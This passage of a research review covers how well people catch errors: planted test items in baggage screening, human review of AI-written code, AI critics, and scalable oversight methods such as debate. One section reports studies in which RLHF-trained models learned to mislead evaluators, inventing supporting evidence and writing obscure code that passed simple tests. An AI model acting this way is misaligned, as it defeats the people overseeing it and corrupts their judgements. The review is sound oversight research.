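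Blasts made up 20% of the images without feedback throughout. On these images, individuals given 20% feedback missed about 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. Balanced feedback lowered the miss rate and raised the false-alarm rate, which brought the two much closer together.

Balanced feedback probably moved the criterion for two reasons. Participants learned how common blasts were from the images whose answers they saw. Only those images counted towards the prizes, so participants also had a motive to set their criterion for an even mixture. The images came in random order, so participants could not apply a stricter criterion to the ones without feedback.

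Under the signal detection model, a miss rate of 37.5% and a false-alarm rate of 12.5% imply a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.4. If balanced feedback moved the criterion to zero and left sensitivity unchanged, both error rates would be about 23%. In 100 images with 20 blasts, people would miss about three fewer and raise eight or nine more false alarms. That change would be worthwhile only if a miss is at least three times as bad as a false alarm.

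Epping and colleagues also tried correcting the answers afterwards. They used the feedback images to work out how far people's estimates were from the truth, and then adjusted each estimate x to a new value y with the formula

ln[y / (1 − y)] = α ln[x / (1 − x)] + β.

A positive β raises every estimate, which has much the same effect as lowering the criterion. Adjusting each person's estimates separately raised the individual miss rate to 58% in the group with 20% feedback. But averaging nine people's adjusted estimates and then adjusting the average as well gave a miss rate of only about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Combining nine yes-or-no answers gave a miss rate of 28%.

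This method can catch a blast that people found suspicious but thought unlikely, but not one that looked normal to all of them. It also needs several opinions on each image, which few workplaces can afford. A platform that labels images to train AI has a further reason to pay for them, because the AI can learn the labelers' bias. An image-recognition program trained on the yes-or-no answers learned much of that bias and missed 24% of blasts.

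### How many errors to plant

Planting more errors makes people more likely to flag both wrong and correct outputs. Suppose an assistant makes one error in every 1,000 outputs. A checker has a sensitivity of 2, considers misses and false alarms equally bad, and uses the best criterion for flagging outputs given the mix of planted and natural errors. The table shows how the checker would judge 10,000 real outputs, ten of which are wrong.

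| Planted share of everything the checker sees | Best criterion | Natural errors caught, out of 10 | Correct outputs rejected, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.45 | 0.1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 3% | 1.72 | 2.4 | 32 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 4.6 | 181 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 6.7 | 608 |

Each increase in the planting rate catches roughly two more natural errors but also adds false alarms. Raising the rate from 3% to 10% adds about 65 false alarms for each additional error caught, and raising it from 10% to 25% adds about 200. Real checkers probably adjust less than this model assumes, and planting may also make them more attentive, which would help them catch more errors without adding false alarms. Still, the best planting rate depends on how burdensome a false alarm is.

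Airport data have not settled this question because they do not show false alarms. The system Buser and colleagues studied counted how many bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained oversized liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. A rising catch rate for planted items could therefore come from better detection or from screeners rejecting more bags. To tell which has happened, an organisation also needs outputs it knows are correct.

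Becker and colleagues suggest inserting scans with known cancers into a radiologist's workload. Cancer is so rare in screening mammograms that planting at the airport rate of 2.9% would mean about eight planted cancers for every real one. Radiologists might then recall more healthy women for further tests.

The number of planted errors also determines how fairly an employer can judge individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. It took an average of 125 planted items per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, and 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when scores have consequences. The required number grew as scores rose, because screeners' scores differed less when nearly everyone was doing well.

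Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 planted items every six months, but most professionals review far fewer outputs. Someone who checks 20 outputs a day, 3% of them with planted errors, would see three planted errors a week and need about 71 weeks to reach 214. By then, the assistant would probably have changed. In such jobs, planted errors are better for measuring how well a whole department catches errors than for deciding who needs retraining.

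Epping and colleagues recommend separating measurement from feedback. An organisation can measure performance on cases where errors are as rare as in real work, and use a separate set with more errors to shift people's criterion for flagging one. Otherwise, it will be recording the catch rate of people who have just been reminded unusually often that errors exist.

### Making planted errors realistic

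People who can recognise a planted error by some irrelevant feature may look for that feature instead of checking the work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from an airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had placed the item among loose objects in a tray, compared with 8% when it was placed in a bag.

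These flaws seem to have made planted items only slightly easier to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search the images. Items at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through solid objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate for planted items would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

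Easy hiding places distorted the scores much more. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers left out images of uncluttered luggage, and a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Planted errors can therefore look authentic and still be too easy to find.

The same could happen with AI output. Experts in Dong and colleagues' study caught the largest scoring errors about twice as often as the smallest, so a school that planted only large errors would overestimate how well its staff catch errors. Reusing the assistant's own past mistakes is more realistic, but this leaves out errors that everyone overlooked, unless the organisation finds them another way, such as by following up patients or thoroughly testing a sample of outputs.

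Timing can also give planted errors away. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) reports that operators at two airports had learned restricted passwords for the planting program. At one of them, operators switched the program off or changed its settings. They once changed the rate from one planted image in about 50 bags, at irregular intervals, to exactly one in every three, which let them predict when the next one would appear. Auditors reported the problem, but when they returned, the password had not been changed and the program was off on one machine. People whose jobs depend on a score have a reason to manipulate it, so someone other than the checkers should control the settings.

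Even well-disguised planted errors can teach people to dismiss real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing in it was planted. A doctor could similarly raise a doubt, learn that it was not a test, and drop it. Airports counter this habit with covert tests that use real objects. An office could counter it by having the program withhold its verdict until the checker has finished investigating.

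### Planting errors in an AI assistant's work

Several experiments with AI assistants have used planted errors for a different purpose. Dong and colleagues planted them to measure how often professionals accept a wrong output, as did Qazi and colleagues. Neither group compared professionals who regularly encountered planted errors at work with those who did not. Yin and colleagues propose paying bonuses for catching planted errors, but their proposal rests on assumptions about how workers would respond.

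The evidence that planting errors improves detection comes from tasks where the checker only has to look at an image, such as of luggage, letters or blood cells. Planting errors may also work well for reading scans, but it is less certain to help with checking a diagnosis or a legal argument. It could make checkers more suspicious, but it would not give them knowledge they lack unless the feedback also explained the mistake.

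Planted errors are also more dangerous in this kind of work. A fictional bomb exists only on the screener's display, so a screener who misses it puts nobody at risk. A wrong dose in a treatment plan can harm a patient if it remains after the review. Suppose that 10,000 real outputs contain ten natural errors, and a hospital adds 300 outputs that each contain a planted error. If this raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%, staff miss two natural errors instead of four, but they also miss 60 planted errors. If the hospital fails to withdraw one in 30 of those, two planted errors reach patients and cancel the benefit.

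The safest way to plant errors is to use whole cases that belong to no current patient or customer, so that a missed error harms no one. Airport screening systems do something similar when they show a complete stored image of a bag with a weapon already inside. Staff can check these images for flaws beforehand and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. But this works only where screeners cannot see that the image doesn't match the real bag in front of them. Similarly, a doctor on a small ward would quickly notice an unfamiliar name.

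If the planted error has to go into a real case, the hospital should keep the original output separate and block any action on the altered version. After the checker answers, the program should show the original for a fresh review, as airports do with the bag. This takes extra time, but otherwise no one would review the original, which could contain a mistake the assistant made itself.

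## Reviewing code written by AI

A missed error does less harm if nobody acts on the work before someone has checked it, and software teams already work this way. A developer submits a change to a program as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed. A colleague, the reviewer, reads it, asks questions, and approves or rejects it. Developers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it, according to Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*

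When a colleague writes a change, the reviewer knows whether the colleague has worked on that part of the program before and can ask why they chose one approach over another. An AI agent produces more code, its fluent style gives few signs of problems, and the person who submits the code may not understand it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

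Reviewers' behaviour differs from what they report. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found.

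*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but people accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Distrust of AI may therefore do little to help reviewers catch its errors, particularly in complex code, where they most need help.

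Some AI-written changes may get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) treats pull requests without comments as unreviewed, though reviewers may have read some of them carefully and approved them without commenting.

### What automatic checks leave for people

Most teams run several automatic checks before a person reads a change. A type checker catches mismatches, such as text where the program needs a number. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Static analysis searches the code for known fault patterns without running it.

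Suppose an agent writes a function that lets customers download their invoices. The type checker confirms that the invoice number is a number, and a test confirms that the right file opens. But the function doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. Every line may be correct, and the automated checks will all pass unless someone wrote a test or rule for this case. The reviewer has to know which line is missing, which makes this much like an omission error.

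Tests are also weaker evidence when the agent wrote them, since an agent that misunderstood the task can write tests that confirm the misunderstanding. Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem aware of this. For AI-written changes, 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 29% for human-written changes. They also relied less on test coverage when the changes were AI-written.

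Tests often miss security faults because the program still does what its users want. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which AI-written repairs passed the tests without removing the vulnerability. Static analysis can find some of these faults, but *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) warns against relying on it alone, after testing two popular tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, on code with known faults.

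It is hard to say how faulty AI-written code is in practice. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real coding sessions using the code scanner Semgrep, and found that "vibe-coded" changes, which people left largely to the agent, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead traced bugs that developers had later fixed back to the changes that caused them, and found no link between agents' pull requests and a higher risk of bugs. Both results could be right. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and so be missing from a count of fixed bugs, and pull requests usually get more scrutiny than code that someone accepts in the middle of a session.

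### Early experiments on security

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web.

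People with the assistant wrote secure answers less often on four of the five tasks. For example, 36% of them wrote database code that an attacker could hijack by typing commands into a form, compared with 7% of those without it. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. One participant got code for signing messages, wrote tests to check that it worked, and submitted it when it passed, but the code was insecure.

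The evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. The assistant's effect on security was borderline (p = 0.056) across all tasks after adjusting for participants' background. *Helpful or Harmful?* also mentions an experiment with 58 people that found only marginal differences, and one with 25 people in which an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. The assistants in these experiments are long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models write insecure code. The overconfidence may last longer, because it depends on whether people can recognise an insecure answer.

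### How many faults developers catch

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent measure of how often programmers catch AI errors. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of whole programs, because assertions are much shorter. The experiment tested whether 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, could tell correct assertions from wrong ones. Each programmer saw ten short Python functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. About half of the assertions were wrong.

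The programmers caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.6, and their criterion was about 0.3, which indicates a mild reluctance to reject assertions. They spent an average of 123 seconds on wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not, and more experienced programmers did no better.

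One function returned the numbers two lists had in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion failed to remove duplicates from the first list, so it would have rejected some correct results. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% recognised the correct assertion. The examples on the screen never had a repeated number in the first list, so participants had to think of that case themselves.

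Explanations of the assertions did not help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. An agent's fluent summary of its own code change could have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test that.

An assertion is much smaller than a pull request, and faults occur less than half the time in real work. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many faults professionals catch in complete AI-written changes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes one. Developers would review agents' changes using either the code alone or the code with the prompt that produced it, a short rationale, or a full record of the agent's session. The researchers would measure faults found, false alarms, and time spent.

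### Instructions, checklists and practice

A single sentence of instruction can greatly improve a review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of human-written Java code for registering users. The code contained two planted vulnerabilities: it wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some reviewers got no special instructions. The rest were told that the researchers were interested in security, and some of these also had to work through a checklist.

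| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Review it for security with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Review it for security with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction multiplied the odds of finding a vulnerability by about eight. Neither checklist made a significant further difference, which is surprising because both had items that pointed to the two faults.

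The effect is much larger than that of most warnings about AI errors, probably because the instruction changed what people were looking for. Many uninstructed reviewers said they had focused on other things, such as readability. Matzen and colleagues likewise improved people's search for unmarked letters by telling them which images mattered most. But an instruction does not supply missing knowledge, and instructed reviewers who overlooked MD5 gave lack of knowledge as their main reason.

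The catch rates also don't show whether the instructed reviewers raised more false alarms. And because the researchers had tried to remove all other faults from the code, they could not test whether attention to security made people miss other kinds. To guard against this, a team could have different people review a risky change for different kinds of fault, though that would cost more. Telling reviewers to look for everything would not solve the problem.

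Courses might supply the missing knowledge, but these experiments offer only correlational evidence. Perry and colleagues found that people who had taken a security class wrote somewhat more secure code (p = 0.049). Braz and colleagues found no significant relationship between having taken security training and finding the password leak.

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course who prompted an AI to write code. When the AI's code passed the tests, the system planted a small bug in it before showing it to the student. Students edited the code themselves more often after a planted bug than after their own prompt had led to faulty code, and their next attempt succeeded more often. But they already knew from failed tests that something was wrong, so they practised finding and repairing faults but not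 the reviewer's first task of suspecting that a fault exists.

In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 220 students in an algorithms course. For half the semester, students solved the hardest homework problem themselves, and for the other half they evaluated ChatGPT's often flawed solution to such a problem. Exam results did not differ significantly. The exams tested knowledge of algorithms, so they cannot show whether students got better at finding errors. They suggest that students can practise evaluation a little without learning less about the subject, which matters because junior programmers can learn less when an AI writes their code.

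No controlled trial appears to have trained reviewers on AI-written code and then counted the faults they caught in new code. Such a trial would not be difficult to design. Researchers could randomly assign professional developers to practise on real faults in one model's code, then have them review both faulty and correct changes from a later model.

### AI critics

Another approach is to have an AI point out possible faults to the reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and recorded them. They also checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code,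 typically for about 50 minutes per answer. They could run the code and look things up.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, even though their colleagues had chosen bugs that were hard for an AI to find. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese et al. acknowledge that some people could surely have beaten the model. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the AI's critique to a person's 63% of the time, but a person had already caught these bugs once, so they were probably easier to find.

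The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors edited its comments, the resulting reviews identified about as many real bugs as the critic alone and included fewer false ones. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms and did little to find bugs the AI had missed.

An AI-generated code review does not always help people find serious faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the AI's comments drew reviewers' attention and led them to report more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they reported or save them time.

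AI reviewers have improved quickly since then. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. In February 2026, the best model identified the bug in one of its top five comments 47.7% of the time. By July, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, reached 71.9%. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and that were discovered only after the team had accepted the change.

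The models did considerably worse on one large company's private code, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. They were also weaker on large changes and were sometimes misled by comments in the code. The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so the catch rate for all bugs could be lower. It also does not count false alarms.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows in a small experiment that context matters when AI reviews code. Claude caught all five planted textbook bugs every time. When the bugs broke a particular business's rules that the AI hadn't been given, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. In one case, the AI flagged a different issue in all five attempts and called the faulty code correct.

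Many of an AI reviewer's comments may also be correct but unimportant to the team. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole programs for bugs and mostly found real ones, but the best setup found only 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers had gone on to fix. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. A developer who has learned that five of every six AI suggestions aren't worth adopting may skim past an important one.

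### When an agent does a day's work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Khojah and colleagues gave participants up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines. At that pace, a change of 3,000 lines would take six and a half hours to read, so a team that reviewed every line would lose much of the time the agent had saved. Reviewers must therefore choose what to read closely, and even highly skilled reviewers can miss faults in the rest.

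*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over inspection entirely, but concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of fault it tends to write. This matters in practice because the same agent had written and reviewed the code in 94% of the conversations Zhong and colleagues found in which an AI reviewed AI-written code. Using a different model for review may help, but it won't have access to unwritten business rules either.

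People can still contribute knowledge that the AI lacks, such as what the customer asked for or why an odd-looking rule exists. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 32% of the developers surveyed blamed wrong AI comments on missing project knowledge of this kind, and that 55% gave their AI reviewers instructions specific to their team or program. Before the agent starts, reviewers can use this knowledge to write down what the program must never do and turn those rules into tests. They can then focus their reading on code where a mistake would do serious harm, such as code that handles payments and access rights.

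This division of labour can also make a reviewer look worse even when fewer faults get through. Suppose that a reviewer alone would catch 50 of 100 faults, but an AI critic first catches 72 and the team fixes them. The remaining 28 are harder, and the reviewer catches only seven. The reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 25%, but the number of faults that get through drops from 50 to 21. If the reviewer had still caught half of the remaining faults, only 14 would have got through. Training reviewers on faults that the AI critic already catches would do little to help them catch the rest, so a course should use the faults it misses.

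## What scalable oversight assumes about human judges

Companies that build AI also depend on people to notice its errors, because they commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. A programmer who misses a fault lets through one faulty change, whereas a rater who misses one may teach the model to produce more faults of the same kind.

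*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made the errors of small, now long-obsolete models harder for people to catch. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program. After RLHF, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were barely more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% with one version of the training and from 53% to 30% with another.

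Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the question-answering model learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model learned to write less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. The programming result is less surprising because Wen and colleagues had based that model's reward on only the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human ratings. But the code then fooled real evaluators in the same way, even though they could write any test they liked.

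Scalable oversight is a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. Its success depends on much the same abilities that radiologists and pilots need for their checks.

### What the human still does

With AI critiques, a model lists possible faults in an output, as CriticGPT did for code. The human decides which of the faults are real and whether the output is acceptable. Recognising a listed fault should be easier than finding it unaided.

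In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In the strict version, the judge settles only one small part of the argument. Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. Each states a total for the first 512 and another for the last 512, and because their overall totals differ, they disagree about at least one half. They then split a half they disagree about in the same way. After ten splits a single invoice is left, and the judge only has to read the amount on it. Most experiments use a looser version, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and chooses the more convincing side.

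An AI can also split a task into parts, answer the parts it is confident about, pass the rest to a person and combine the results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with a model that split each question into about nine parts on average and passed a fifth of them to people. The person answers those parts and has to trust that all the parts together settle the original question.

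Each method replaces a hard judgement with an easier one. For human judges to remain useful as AI improves, four assumptions have to hold:

- Judges are right more often than chance on the small question put to them.
- Judges stay as careful when errors become rare.
- Judges' mistakes are independent of the AI's.
- Training or assistance improves judges as fast as the AI improves.

### Judging better than chance

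Even a small advantage over chance is valuable if many judges vote. If 101 independent judges are each right 58% of the time on a question with two answers, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy, as it did with the rare blood cells.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging experiment. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read but the judges could not. The judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single AI advocate that argued for the wrong answer half of the time, and 60% without any help.

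Two other experiments tested debate on factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, with judges chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often people were right. Where there are two starting figures, the first is for people who then saw a debate and the second is for people who heard one advocate.

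| Experiment | Before or without help | After a debate | After one advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: stories | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: judges with mainstream beliefs | 64% / 63% | 71% | 56% |
| Carro and colleagues: science and technology | 41% / 51% | 58% | 49% |

Debate beat a single advocate in each experiment, but the judges in the newest one were close to chance. Going by the percentages, 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, which could easily happen by guessing. Carro and colleagues also had people read a debate before a group discussion, and including them brings accuracy to about 61%, which is more convincingly above chance.

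Khan and colleagues' judges probably did so much better because they had evidence they could rely on. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, so a debater could not invent one unnoticed. Khan and colleagues expect debate to need verifiable evidence of this kind, since a debater could otherwise make up a story in which the wrong answer is right. Their judges had also been selected and had practised. Thirty people trained, and the 21 of them who passed a test then judged several batches of questions before the final experiment.

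Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. In Carro and colleagues' larger pool, the same cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. A developer could train an AI only on verdicts that judges were sure about, but this would leave out the questions they found hardest.

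A single advocate who is wrong half the time is also a poor model of a real assistant, which usually gives the answer it rates as most likely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared assisted judges with people who could consult a leading model, and found no overall advantage for the assisted judges in either of two studies. It also reports that no known published test with human judges had shown such an advantage with a modern model. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so people would have done better to accept an honest AI's answer than to judge a debate. Debate is therefore most useful where developers cannot assume that the AI's answer is honest.

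### Staying careful when errors are rare

When errors are rare, people have less reason to look for them and tend to miss a larger share. Debate partly avoids this problem because one of the two sides is always wrong, so the judge never sees a long run of correct output, even if the AI alone would answer correctly 99.9% of the time. This protection disappears if judges can tell which side is defending the AI's usual answer, because they could then pick that side without reading the arguments.

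AI critiques don't ensure that judges stay attentive when errors are rare. Suppose an assistant makes one error in 1,000 outputs, and a critic flags 90% of errors and 1% of correct outputs. For every real error it flags, it flags about 11 correct outputs. Judges who keep finding that the critic's objections are mistaken have good reason to read them less closely.

Another solution is to send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI that searches the web and rates whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model is accurate. On 1,918 sentences, its ratings were right 87.7% of the time, while the majority vote of several human raters was right 80.6% of the time. They then let people decide the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. People were right on 71.3% of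 these and the AI on only 60.5%, so combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

If people checked every rating, they would encounter an AI error in about one of every eight sentences. The AI was wrong on about four in ten of the 280 sentences they received, which gave them good reason to pay attention. But the figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors in total, and that only about 111 were among those 280 sentences. More than half of its errors never reached a person because the AI was too confident in them.

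This kind of sorting fails completely if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance on questions that tested whether people and AI could detect deception. None of these experiments tested whether judges stay careful over months of work in which errors are very rare.

### Making different mistakes from the AI

A judge helps most when they tend to be right where the AI is wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5-mini and members of the public questions from eight sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the public's majority answer was right on 49.9%.

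People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, which is about 29% of the AI's errors. If people's mistakes had been independent of the AI's, they would have been right on about half of those errors. The best rule for choosing between the two answers reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone that the study was far too small to confirm. Experts might well have corrected more of the AI's errors, since some of the questions required graduate-level science.

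Showing people an AI's ideas can make their mistakes more like the AI's. On the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues gave people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the AI's first choice was right, but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Most of the improvement therefore came on questions the AI already got right.

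Jain and colleagues found a form of help that avoided this. They compared nine versions of their fact-checking assistant with no assistance, on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Raters who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict or reasoning, were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had rated correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. On the sentences the AI had rated wrongly, raters were right on 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm there.

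Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Seeing the verdict with only a confidence score also made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. Warnings that the information could be misleading did not prevent this. An organisation that wants an independent judgement should therefore show people what the AI found before showing them its conclusion.

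Ratings from people who saw only the evidence, combined with the AI's more confident ratings, were 91.3% accurate on the full set, two percentage points better than the earlier combination with unassisted raters. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the combination with unassisted raters reached 90.3% when those raters were more practised.

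Help from other AIs may not be independent either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so an AI critic may miss the errors that the judge needs help with. Carro and colleagues saw a related problem when AIs acted as judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when the judges were drawn from five different models, but did not improve it when all seven were copies of the same model.

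Training a model can also make its errors depend on what evaluators miss. Wen and colleagues' models learned to make errors that evaluators tended to miss, so the evaluators' earlier performance was a poor guide to how many of the new errors they would catch.

### Keeping up with the AI

Practice can improve judges. Without help, individual raters in Jain and colleagues' first round were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of people. Less able raters may have dropped out between rounds, so learning may not explain the whole gain. Even in the later round, individual raters were less accurate than the AI had been at the start.

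The search results and quotations no longer measurably helped the practised raters, and the full assistant, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were working alone. Assistance may have to change when either the judges or the AI improve.

It is harder for judges to learn from practice when nobody can tell them whether they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied on the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser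 persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

Four conversations is a small number, and the researchers chose questions that most people found difficult, whereas scalable oversight is intended for questions that are difficult for everyone. Judges can practise only on questions with known answers, so their skill has to carry over to questions without known answers. The experiments on simulated spacecraft give some reason to doubt that it will, since practice with one kind of failure helped little with another.

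Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how success depends on the gap between the overseer and the AI. They expressed ability in Elo points, a scale that chess players use. If two players' ratings are E₁ and E₂, the first is expected to win with probability

1 / [1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)].

A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent should win about 9% of games, and one rated 800 points below should win about 1%. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four oversight games at a fixed gap in strength between the overseer and the system, but success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. The games were simplified contests, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in real work.

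Khan and colleagues found that AI judges picked the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, because the improvement helped the side arguing for the truth more than the other side. With a single advocate, greater persuasiveness lowered the judges' accuracy. Whether a more capable AI is easier or harder to oversee can therefore depend on whether an equally capable opponent argues against it.

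### When the AI is better than its checker

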